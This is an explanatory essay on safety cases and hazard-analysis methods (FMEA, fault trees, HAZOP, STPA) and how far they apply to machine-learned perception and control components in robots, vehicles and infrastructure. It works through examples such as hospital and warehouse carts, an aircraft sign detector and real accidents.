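# Safety cases for AI inside robots and infrastructure: do the methods of systems engineering carry over?

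## What systems engineering, safety cases and learned components are

Systems engineering is the practice of making many parts work together. Systems engineers decide what an aircraft, a power station or a rail network has to do, divide the work among its parts, and check that the assembled system serves the people who own, run and regulate it. Where a system could kill someone, engineers in many industries also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Both practices developed around parts that people had designed in detail. Cars, robots and industrial plants now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and engineers disagree about how much of the older practice still works for them.

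### Two disciplines and one machine

The Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK) is a free online reference for the field's common knowledge. Art Pyster and David Olwell started it in 2009 with more than 70 authors. According to SEBoK's *Version 2.13* (2025), its main funders are the International Council on Systems Engineering, the Systems Council of the IEEE (a professional body for electrical engineers) and Stevens Institute of Technology. SEBoK's *Systems Engineering and Other Disciplines*, an article with no named author, describes software engineering and systems engineering as "intimately intertwined". It cites a five-page 1994 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm.

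Gibson reports in *Software and Systems Engineering Integration* that in 1994 Boehm was concerned about how poorly the two disciplines fitted together, although software had become central to modern systems. As early as 1975, according to Gibson, Boehm thought it counterproductive for software engineers to adopt the reliability techniques of systems engineering. Doubts about carrying methods between the two disciplines are therefore about fifty years old. Boehm later worked on SEBoK and helped introduce the project to a defence-industry conference in *Systems Engineering Management and the Relationship of Systems Engineering to Project Management* (Boehm, Conrow and colleagues, 2010).

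SEBoK bases the claim on practical reasons: software now provides most of the functions of commercial and government systems, and it is often the "glue" between complex components. *Software Engineering in the Systems Engineering Life Cycle*, by Hilburn, Fairley and Squires, reports that a joint workshop of the professional bodies found that software "often shapes the system architecture", drives much of the system's complexity and makes the system harder to verify. The workshop also found that the relation between the two disciplines was not well understood.

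SEBoK treats systems engineering and software engineering as separate disciplines. Software engineering covers the construction of software, which systems engineering does not, but it leaves out hardware, so neither contains the other. *Systems Engineering and Software Engineering*, by Fairley, Hilburn and colleagues, attributes the remaining differences to education and work experience, and to the contrast between software and physical material, which leads the two groups to apply the same concept differently. It also lists the methods that software engineers adopted from systems engineering (requirements engineering, functional decomposition, interface specification and traceability) and those that systems engineers adopted from software engineering (iterative development, continuous integration and use cases). The first group forms much of the basis of a traditional safety argument, and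 all the methods in it assume that somebody can write down what a part should do.

This claim concerns two professions, their training and their shared tools, and does not yet address safety. Hilburn and colleagues also make a claim about cyber-physical systems, which are machines or networks in which software senses and controls physical processes. Examples include smart cars, power grids and robotic factories. In such systems, Hilburn and colleagues write, "there is no clear distinction between software elements and the whole system solution".

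How to judge a machine's safety depends on how strongly its parts affect one another, regardless of how closely its engineers work together. Software and hardware engineers could share an office and a vocabulary while building a machine whose parts barely interact, and then inspecting the parts one at a time would be enough. Two firms that never communicate could also build the halves of a tightly coupled machine, and the danger would still come from the coupling.

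The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that studying parts separately and adding up the results works if each part operates independently, behaves the same alone as in the whole, is not in a feedback loop, and interacts with other parts in ways that an analyst can examine pair by pair. Weight meets these conditions, so a system's weight can be found by adding up the weights of its parts. A software controller does not meet them because its job places it in a feedback loop, where the sensor readings it acts on depend on what it did a moment earlier.

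Their best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, as expected. The software requirements did not mention these signals, so the software treated them as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Both the legs and the software worked as specified. A more everyday example involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

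### Failures and hazards

In ordinary speech the lander failed, but engineers use the word more narrowly, and much of the argument over AI depends on that narrower meaning. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) says a component or system fails when it does not or cannot perform its intended function, as determined by the requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Leveson adds that if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable. A failure mode is one particular way in which a component stops doing what its designers specified.

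Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Losses include death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure. A hazard is a property of the whole system, whichever part causes it. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop is in a hazardous state whether the cause is a worn brake pad, a late command or a wrong speed limit in the map.

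Reliability is the probability that a part meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. It is a different property from safety, and the two can conflict. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it does so at a higher pressure and causes more damage. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but they can't determine whether it is safe without knowing which plant it will be used in.

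Not all systems engineers have adopted this view, and SEBoK itself contains both this view and a competing one. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025) adopts an international standard's definition of safety as the expectation that a *system* will not, under defined conditions, reach a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. But a table in SEBoK's *System Safety* describes hazard identification as identifying potential failure modes. An analyst of the Mars lander who followed that description would have found no hazard in the false leg signals, because nothing in the legs or the software was going to fail.

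### What a safety case contains

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote the standard definition of a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They stress that engineers should start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. The profession uses the term "paper safety" for a case written at the end to approve a finished product.

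Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three building blocks. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For an imaginary cart that carries linen through a hospital, with invented numbers, a very small safety case might run:

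- Claim: the cart is acceptably safe in the corridors of this hospital at walking pace.
- Argument: it can hurt someone only by moving while a person is within its stopping distance, so it is enough that it sees people in time and stops.
- Evidence: in brake tests with a full load on a wet floor, the longest stopping distance was 0.9 metres.
- Evidence: in 50,000 recorded corridor scenes with a person in them, the camera model detected the person from at least 2 metres away in 49,950.

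Real safety cases run to many pages, and engineers usually draw them as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, boxes for goals branch into smaller goals until each ends in an item of evidence, with further symbols for the reasoning and the context. The other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, is named after its three kinds of node. Both are meant to make the reasoning easy to criticize. For instance, the argument about the cart overlooks the possibility that it parks across a fire door, which no brake test would reveal. Feakins and colleagues complain that one published safety case for a large AI model attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Deleting the second line of the cart's safety case would create the same problem, because readers would have to guess how 50,000 pictures of corridors relate to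 injuries.

### What is different about a learned component

The two items of evidence concern very different things, though they look alike. An engineer who wants to know why the cart brakes when it does can find the rule in the control program, but the camera model contains no such rule. Its developers chose a large adjustable formula and a set of labelled pictures, and a training program changed the numbers in the formula until its answers matched the labels well enough. The specification amounts to "detect people" plus the labelled pictures, because nobody wrote down what a person looks like, and it is doubtful that anybody could.

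Developers therefore learn what the model does largely by testing it. Lee and colleagues say that developers of AI models in general discover the models' capabilities after training, whereas designers of older systems defined capabilities beforehand. A programmer who corrects one rule in a conventional program can often show which other functions depend on it, but retraining can change all the numbers in the model together. A new version that is better at detecting wheelchairs may therefore be worse at detecting people on crutches, and the results from the 50,000 scenes apply to a model that is no longer on the cart. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which the maker freezes after certification, and they note that the supplier of a bought-in model may change it without telling the firm that uses it.

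They are writing mostly about generative and agentic AI, the large models that produce text or carry out tasks on a computer, and some of what they describe fits a cart's camera poorly. Nobody prompts the camera model, the hospital can refuse updates, and a model with fixed numbers can be made to give the same answer to the same picture every time. But even a small frozen model has no specification, and people still depend on testing to find out what it does.

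### The dispute over known failure modes

Lee and colleagues conclude from these differences that traditional safety cases rely on "well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures, and known failure modes", and that modern AI systems have the opposite properties. In their account of the older practice, designers build to a precise specification, and analysts list the hazards with techniques such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail and traces the effects upward. The designers then add backups, physical barriers and procedures, and the safety case is a deduction of the whole system's safety from claims about its parts. Without the specification and the list of failure modes, this deduction has no premises. Safety can then only be inferred from tests, and the inference needs renewing whenever the model or its surroundings change.

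Lee and colleagues grant that safety engineers have long dealt with probabilities, human operators and systems that drift from their original design. They argue that AI changes where and when uncertainty arises, with much of it appearing only after the system is built. Their support for this thesis is a review of 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments. The example they work through is a government system for evaluating tenders, which doesn't control physical equipment, so applying the thesis to robots and power grids is an extension of their work.

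The systems-theoretic school around Leveson's work replies that component failures are only one source of accidents, and that analyzing systems part by part was becoming inadequate well before modern AI. Leveson and Thomas grant that this approach worked well enough for older electromechanical systems. Complex software then broke its assumptions, as the Mars lander showed. Their 2018 account of traditional hazard analysis is close to the one Lee and colleagues gave eight years later, and they use it to argue for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from losses and the control loop.

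Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the reply directly to AI. They reject the assumption that AI is so different from other technologies that safety engineers must start from scratch. They argue that a responsible designer needs benchmark scores for accuracy, robustness or "alignment", but that these scores measure properties of a component and do not establish safety. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, and offered this as sufficient evidence. The subsystem in the MAX differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft did not crash.

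The reply looks right about hazards but incomplete about evidence. The hospital's engineers can list "cart moving with a person inside its stopping distance" as a hazard without knowing anything about the camera model, and it would stay on the list if they replaced the model with a laser scanner or a human driver. Lee and colleagues partly concede this when they write that nobody can assess the safety of a model apart from the system around it. But the engineers still have to show that the cart will avoid the hazard, and that depends on the 50 scenes in which the model missed someone. If those scenes have nothing in common, the model misses about one person in a thousand. If all 50 show someone lying on the floor, that figure is useless for a patient who has just fallen. Taking a systems view, the engineers can see that this difference matters, but not which case they have.

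Asking whether learned components inherit the methods of systems engineering is too coarse, because "inherit" can mean three things. The first is that engineers can carry out the method. A team can certainly fill in an FMEA table for the camera model, with a row for "misses a person" and another for "sees a person who is not there". The second is that the method's assumptions still hold, for example that the rows cover the ways the model goes wrong, or that a backup camera running the same model will not miss the same people. The third is that the finished analysis supports as strong a claim as it did before learned components, which it may not, even when a team has done everything properly. Lee and colleagues observe that many arguments about AI risk are now comparisons of the form "no worse than baseline". For the linen cart, the baseline would be a porter with a trolley, which never had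 a safety case.

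## Listing the ways a component can fail

Engineers have two long-established methods for tracing how failed parts can make a machine dangerous. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts and works up to the effects of their failures, while a fault tree starts with a dangerous event and works down to the part failures that could cause it. Both methods were developed for hardware. They require a list of the ways each part can fail and, for ranking failures or calculating probabilities, some idea of how often each failure happens.

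### FMEA on a brake valve

Suppose the hospital's linen cart has hydraulic brakes, and a valve lets fluid press the pads against the wheels when the controller orders a stop. Mohr (2002), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, puts two questions to each element of a system: how can it fail, and what will happen to the system and its surroundings if it does? *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) divides the work into six steps. The analyst writes down the valve's function, lists the ways it could stop performing that function, finds the causes of each, and traces the effects on the brakes and then on the whole cart. The fifth step is to score each failure mode for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection (how hard it is to notice), and to multiply the scores. The last step is to propose remedies. With invented scores from 1 to 10,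 part of the valve's table might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the cart | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays shut | Burnt-out coil | Cannot stop | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Opens slowly | Dirt in the fluid | Stops in 1.5 metres instead of 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Stays open | Broken spring | Brakes drag and the cart stands still | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

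The slow valve ranks as a much higher risk than the dead one, because a pressure test at the start of each shift would catch the dead valve but might miss the slow one.

Severity is a judgement, but a team can estimate occurrence from past failures. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scoring guide, ties the occurrence ranks to defects per million opportunities, and a firm that has fitted the same valve to 10,000 machines can count how many have failed. The ranks are still rough, since the same guide recommends settling small disagreements by averaging, so that a 2 and a 6 become a 4. The effects column is harder to fill in than it looks. Bombarda and Conti (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, modelled 13 realistic faults in an electric bicycle's control system and simulated what each would do. For five of them, the result was not what the engineers expected.

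### Fault trees and the linen cart

Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 and Boeing developed them further, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from making more. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to quantitative methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the standard fault tree manual, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, in 1981.

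The analyst puts the dangerous event at the top of the tree and joins it to possible causes through gates. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. If two causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, the gates give:

- AND: p × q
- OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which for small numbers is very nearly p + q

Independence is the standard assumption, as *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) explains, because the gates are supposed to capture every dependency already.

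For the cart, the top event is "fails to stop for a person in its path". Two causes sit under an OR gate: the brakes fail, say once in a million demands, or the camera model misses the person, say once in a thousand. The probability of the top event is then 0.000001 + 0.001, or 0.001001. Perfect brakes would lower it to 0.001, and brakes ten times worse would raise it only to 0.00101. A second set of brakes would put an AND gate on that branch and cut the chance of brake failure to one in a trillion, provided that no common cause, such as a shared pump, disabled both sets. The total would still be about 0.001, because it depends almost entirely on how often the camera model misses a person.

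The model's miss rate, 50 in 50,000 recorded scenes, is very different from a valve's failure rate because it depends heavily on the mix of scenes. Suppose 50 of the scenes show someone lying on the floor and the model misses 25 of those people. The other 25 misses are spread over 49,950 scenes, about one in 2,000. If the hospital then moves the cart to a ward where two in every hundred people it meets are on the floor, the miss rate becomes 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.0005, or about one in 95. That is more than ten times the original rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

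Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the general form. A frozen network is repeatable, so for any particular picture x it is simply right or wrong. Its probability of failure is the combined probability of all the pictures it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

The only source of randomness in this formula is P(x), which describes the environment where the model works. A valve's failure rate also depends on its environment, including heat and dirt, but engineers know the main influences and can test the valve across their range. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's sensors and software, models a detector's rates of missed and false detections as depending on the object's size and colour, the sensor's resolution and the weather, and it gives these factors only as examples.

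### Why ordinary software already strained these methods

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees assume random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. If two parts of a program can write to the same variable at the wrong moment, every copy has that fault from the start, and only a design change removes it. Safety engineers call failures caused by such faults systematic.

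Software can also do harm while meeting its specification, as it did on the Mars lander. Khlaaf gives two requirements for an automated car: it should get into the correct lane for its next turn, and it should not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. An analyst who had only the first requirement would list "does not reach the lane" as a failure mode, but would not list reaching the lane by cutting somebody off, because the car would have met the requirement.

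Pai explains that recommended practice in aviation leaves errors in conventional software out of the fault tree, so they need no failure rate. Developers instead follow a process to find and correct errors before the aircraft flies, and the process is more rigorous when the consequences of an error would be more severe. It depends on checking the code against written requirements, which a learned component mostly lacks.

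Pai therefore puts the learned component back into the fault tree. The example is a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns a distracted crew. Its fault tree includes a malfunction of the sign detector as an event, with a permitted probability of two in 10,000 per taxi operation. Pai acknowledges that this departs from usual practice and justifies it with the formula above.

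Khlaaf would not allow this, and considers hardware techniques inapplicable to machine learning, partly because models behave non-deterministically. That reason does not hold for a frozen sign detector, which is as repeatable as any other program. The argument that failures are systematic is stronger. If the detector fails once on a picture of a faded sign in evening light, it will fail on that picture every time. Pai's definition accommodates this, but the resulting probability depends on both the model and the airport, so a supplier could not print it on a data sheet.

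### Wrong outputs and their causes

FMEA also needs a list of failure modes, and whether engineers can write one for a learned component depends on where they look. The list is short at the interface where the cart's camera model sends detected people and their positions to the braking controller. The model can miss a person, report one who isn't there, put one in the wrong place or report one too late. Engineers can be fairly sure this list is complete because they designed the message, and a message of that form can be wrong in only a limited number of ways.

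The causes of a failure are harder to list. The model might miss a person because of a white gown against a white wall, low sun through the window at the end of the corridor, a drip stand in front of the face, or some combination of these that nobody has thought of. A valve has few parts and people understand them, so dirt, wear and a burnt-out coil cover much of what goes wrong. No comparable list exists for a network with millions of adjustable numbers.

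Recent FMEA tables for AI tend to mix failure modes with their causes. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, list eight failure modes for a traffic-sign recognizer and present them as all the conceivable ones. One is mistaking one sign for another, and a separate one is the same wrong output caused by an attacker altering the image. For the ordinary mistake, the causes they list are a defect in the algorithm, insufficient training data and ambiguous signs. "Insufficient training data" does not identify which images are missing, so it is harder to act on than a mechanical cause such as "dirt in the fluid", which a mechanic knows how to clean.

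The other columns were more useful to them. They rated the severity of confusing each sign with each other sign, from 0 for harmless to 2 for a possible serious accident, and took the frequency of each confusion from test images. The best of their three models was right on 98.13% of 6,315 images. Of its roughly 118 mistakes, 17 were severe, 27 were minor and the rest were harmless on their scale. When they combined the three models in a vote that gave more weight to the safer ones, severe mistakes fell to 11 and minor ones to 24. This is a good use of FMEA, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a harmless confusion from a 30 limit read as 80.

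Both the severity scores and the frequencies need care, though. The severity table gives a 0 to reading a stop sign as "go right", which is harmless only if nothing is coming. The frequencies also changed with the test images. The best model made 16 severe mistakes on another random half of the test set, and 118 after the researchers slightly altered the images to mislead it.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) start from the causes, tracing each of five general weaknesses of neural networks in cars to a hazard. Poor generalization leads to missed objects, heavy computation to late perception, implausible outputs to false obstacles, and sensitivity to small input changes to misclassification. These hazards are again the few wrong outputs at the interface. The fifth weakness, lack of explainability, fits badly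 because its hazard, the inability to validate or debug the model, is a problem for the engineers and not a state of the car. They rate each hazard by its severity, the driver's exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to take control, following the car industry's standard procedure, which does not rate how often the network is wrong.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) has a broader table of 12 failure modes that also covers AI agents and lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. This table too mixes causes, such as drift in the incoming data, with outputs, such as unsupported statements. It works well enough as a checklist for designers, but it contains no occurrence scores.

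### Guide words for perception

A method from the chemical industry comes closer to listing wrong outputs and nothing else. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each flow in a plant and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", asking each time what would follow. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted this to perception at the University of York. They treated information about the scene as the flow. From the eleven classical guide words they dropped "before" and "after", since the order in which a car notices things mattered less to them than what it believes is there, and they added "intermittent". The resulting ten fall into five groups:

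| Wrong output | Guide words | A case they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No or not, less, part of | Pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
| Invented | More, as well as | A cloud that a Tesla displayed as a crossing truck |
| Wrong kind or direction | Other than, reverse | The moon, taken for an amber traffic light |
| Wrong time | Early, late | An Uber test car that identified a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
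| Unsteady | Intermittent | The same car, which kept reclassifying her |

The last case shows why they wanted the extra word. In Tempe, Arizona, the car detected Elaine Herzberg some seconds before it killed her. But its software discarded an object's past movements whenever it changed the object's classification, and at one point it predicted that she would move along the turning lanes rather than across the road. An analyst who considered only "missed" and "invented" as failures might never have asked what happens when the classification keeps changing.

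Molloy and McDermid then worked through part of a lane-keeping system, covering lane centring by camera and cruise control by radar on motorways, main roads and town streets. For lane centring they examined six quantities, including the drivable area, the lane markings and the curvature of the road. If the car treats too large an area as drivable, it may use the hard shoulder on a motorway and the cycle lane or pavement in town. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead puts that car behind or inside one's own. A forward-facing radar should never report that, so a simple check can reject it. Even errors this obvious are worth listing, because a medical device they had previously analysed caused two deaths partly because it did not react to impossible values.

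The column for causes is much weaker. Every row of the lane-centring analysis lists "Incorrect interpretation of camera data", which is never wrong but doesn't help anyone decide which pictures to collect. The tables contain no frequencies, and Molloy and McDermid leave failures that affect several functions at once for later work. Their appendix on emergency braking also wrongly lists the brakes as coming on too early if the radar reports the car ahead as farther away than it is. They would come on too late. The guide word prompted the right question, but the analysts still had to work out the correct answer, as the bicycle engineers did.

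Guide words are still used. *EHAZOP* (2024) applies a similar set to the ethical hazards of an assistive robot. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses four guide words, including "intermittent", to identify eight hazards for driverless vehicles in a depot. It then assesses the hazards separately for speeds below and above 10 miles an hour, and for areas with and without unrestricted pedestrian access.

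By contrast, *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) rates fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP all "weak" for learning-based systems, arguing that all three assume failed components. It rates its own extension of Leveson's method, STPA, "strong". The criticism is fair to FMEA as most people practise it, but less fair to HAZOP as the York researchers used it. Nothing in the Tesla had broken when it displayed a truck in the sky, yet HAZOP's guide word "as well as" covers that error.

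### What a short list of wrong outputs is good for

Because the list depends on the interface, it stays valid when the model is retrained or replaced, just as the list of hazards does. Molloy and McDermid hope that carmakers will share such lists, as aircraft makers do. For example, the hazards of ordinary landing gear are well known, so when Airbus gave the A380 steerable wheels, engineers could add the hazard of landing with them out of line. Designers can also use the list to decide which safeguards to build, such as the check on impossible distances, and testers can use it to decide which mistakes to count.

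Failure rates have to be measured separately, and accident reports are not enough to do it. Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes and refuse to calculate rates from them, because such reports seldom record how much the system was in use. Ten missed pedestrians could be a poor record or an excellent one, depending on how many the system encountered.

A list with one row per error also leaves out errors that occur together, which are often the ones that matter. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its software keeps track of the vehicle through short gaps in detection and loses it only after nine misses in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that misses the vehicle in one image is likely to miss it in the next, because the vehicle looks almost the same. If misses were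 independent and happened once in a thousand images, 14 in a row would practically never occur.

Pai's sign detector shows how much can depend on whether misses are independent. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. Pai allows the model to miss the sign in up to one image in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more in 12 images is about 5 in 100,000, well below the target of two in 10,000. But if the model misses a sign in all 12 images whenever it misses it in one, the chance is one in ten, or 500 times the target. Pai knows that successive images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set the requirements. Developers still have to verify the finished component on realistic sequences of images.

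## Starting from losses: hazard analysis of the control loop

STPA, the method from Leveson's school, works in the opposite direction from FMEA. Analysts start with the harm they want to prevent, work out which states of the whole machine could lead to it, and look for commands that would put the machine into one of those states. Last, they ask what might cause such a command. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps, and an analyst can complete the first three without knowing what is inside the controller, so the method looks well suited to a machine with a learned component.

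### From losses to a control loop

Suppose a learned model controls a cart that carries boxes around a warehouse. The model on the hospital's linen cart only detected people, but this one issues three commands: drive, brake and turn. Its inputs are camera images and readings of speed and load.

The team starts by listing losses. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, so a damaged reputation can count as well as a death. For the cart, two are enough: somebody is hurt, or goods are damaged. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

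- H1: the cart is moving with a person within its stopping distance.
- H2: the cart is standing in front of a fire exit.
- H3: the cart tips over.

A cart parked in front of a warehouse fire exit is a hazard even though it hurts nobody on most days, because the definition of a hazard assumes worst-case surroundings, which here include a fire. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which names a component. A team that listed "brake failure" at this stage would be naming a cause, and might then overlook other causes, such as a brake command that never arrived. The team then restates each hazard as a constraint on the whole system, for example that the cart must not stand in front of a fire exit.

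In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Here, a shift supervisor at the top gives jobs to a scheduling program, which sends destinations to the learned model. The model commands the motors, brakes and steering, and receives feedback from the cameras and sensors. The diagram shows authority and the flow of information, not the physical wiring. In drawing it, the team does not assume that commands are obeyed or that feedback is accurate.

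Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a mistake. Suppose the only map of the fire exits is in the scheduling program, which sends the model only a destination. The model can stop the cart anywhere, but its only information about which doors to keep clear is whatever the cameras pick up. An engineer could notice this and add the missing line to the diagram before anyone had collected training pictures.

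### Ninety-six rows

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, the commands that lead to a hazard when the controller gives or withholds them in a certain context. The context is essential, because a command that was unsafe everywhere would never have made it into the design. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, defined an unsafe control action formally as a combination of four parts:

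(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the source controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. The context is made up of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with a value. One entry for the cart would be:

- SC: the learned model
- T: not provided
- CA: brake
- Co: a person is within stopping distance = yes

In this definition T has only two values, "provided" and "not provided", and Thomas handles timing in extra columns. The handbook, published five years later, has four types. The controller may fail to give a command, give one it should not, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. The handbook also adds a fifth part, a link to the hazard, which would be H1 here.

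Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and any command it gives has a start and an end. But according to Thomas, early users of STPA did not consider commands that last too long. That possibility was added to the list only in 2011, after the new procedure revealed unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed.

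Three yes-or-no variables describe the cart's context: whether a person is within stopping distance, whether the load is tall, and whether the cart is in front of a fire exit. They can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the number of rows to judge is:

3 commands × 4 types × 8 contexts = 96

Eight of these judgements concern the brake command when a person is within stopping distance and the load is low:

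| Type | No fire exit | In front of a fire exit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The cart keeps moving towards the person | The cart keeps moving towards the person |
| Given | Safe | The cart blocks the exit |
| Wrong time | Too late: the cart reaches the person before it stops | Too late: the cart reaches the person before it stops |
| Wrong duration | Too short: the cart rolls on into the person | Too long: the cart still blocks the exit after the person has gone |

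One cell can hold several entries. Leveson and Thomas also have analysts consider whether a well-timed command is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Braking too gently would be as bad for the person as braking too late.

The number of rows does not depend on how the controller works, so the cart would have the same 96 rows, and the same list of hazards, with a different kind of controller. Thomas says that the unsafe actions for train doors are the same whether a person or a program operates the doors, and a neural network would not change those actions either.

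The table's rows are often most useful where they conflict. When the cart is in front of a fire exit and a person is ahead, the table lists both braking and not braking as hazardous. Somebody has to decide which is worse, and would presumably have the cart stop, then move off as soon as the person has gone. If nobody decides, the trained model will still do something in this situation, but nobody will know what until it happens in the warehouse.

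Thomas found a more serious conflict in a nuclear power plant. Closing the main steam isolation valve contains the damage when a steam generator tube bursts or a pipe leaks, but it also reduces cooling, so other systems have to make up the difference. Four variables with two values each gave 16 contexts. In seven of them, all with inadequate cooling from the other systems, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. Nuclear engineers and regulators told Thomas that earlier safety analyses might not have examined these seven cases. They provisionally thought it might be best to leave the valve open in one case and close it in the other six. Existing controllers did not factor in the other cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture.

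### Where the open-ended list comes back

The cart's table covers only the conditions chosen as variables, which leave out wet floors and forklifts reversing out of aisles. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows, so a fourth would make 192, and ten variables would make 12,288.

Thomas suggests deriving the variables from the hazards. In a machine that treats tumours with proton beams, one hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. The area about to receive radiation depends on the aim of the beam and the patient's position, which depends on the table and how the patient is lying on it. The same procedure works for the cart. H1 depends on where people are and on the stopping distance, which depends on the speed, the load and the grip of the floor. A careful analyst would therefore find the wet floor by working back from H1.

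This is better than brainstorming, but Thomas concedes that it still depends on the user identifying the right variables and values. Google engineers were less cautious in their slides for SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference on keeping large computer services running, where they promised a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

Analysts can also leave out values. In Thomas's example, listing the states of a train door as "open" and "closed" misses that it can be partly open. Thomas also keeps tables small by grouping details, so that "emergency" covers fire, smoke, toxic gas and any other reason to evacuate. The cart's "person within stopping distance" groups people who are standing, crouching or lying on the floor. This grouping is right for deciding when the cart should brake, since it should brake for all of them. But if analysts also use it to predict when the cart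 will brake, it may hide the difference between standing and lying down, which mattered so much for the linen cart.

A further stage of Thomas's procedure deals with what a controller can sense. The train door controller has a light curtain and a force sensor to indicate whether somebody is in the doorway. In the nuclear plant, a high water level or radioactivity in the steam generator is a sign of a burst tube. Engineers write down the rules that link sensor readings to such conditions, and software combines these rules with the small table to produce a very large table of sensor readings. The software then simplifies the result into requirements short enough for experts to review. Thomas warns that a controller can wrongly infer the state of the system it controls from its sensors, and that analysts may find such flaws only at this more detailed level.

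On the cart, the rule would have to connect camera pictures with people, and the firm trained a model because nobody could write that rule. Software could not expand the table to cover every picture either, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about a million trillion trillion. The 96 rows therefore cover what the model must not do in the chosen contexts, but not which pictures will make it do those things.

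Learned components also weaken a check that Thomas recommends. STPA treats every controller as having a process model, which is its internal representation of what it controls. Thomas points out that this model has to include every variable in the hazardous contexts, since a controller cannot avoid braking in front of a fire exit without representing where the exits are. Engineers can check a hand-written program for a variable that records exit locations. A neural network trained to map images directly to commands has no such labelled variable, so they would have to test whether its commands change near an exit.

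The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could occur. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might go wrong: it breaks down physically, its rules for choosing commands are flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, or its process model does not match reality. A correct command can also fail to have its intended effect, for instance because the wheels slide on a wet runway.

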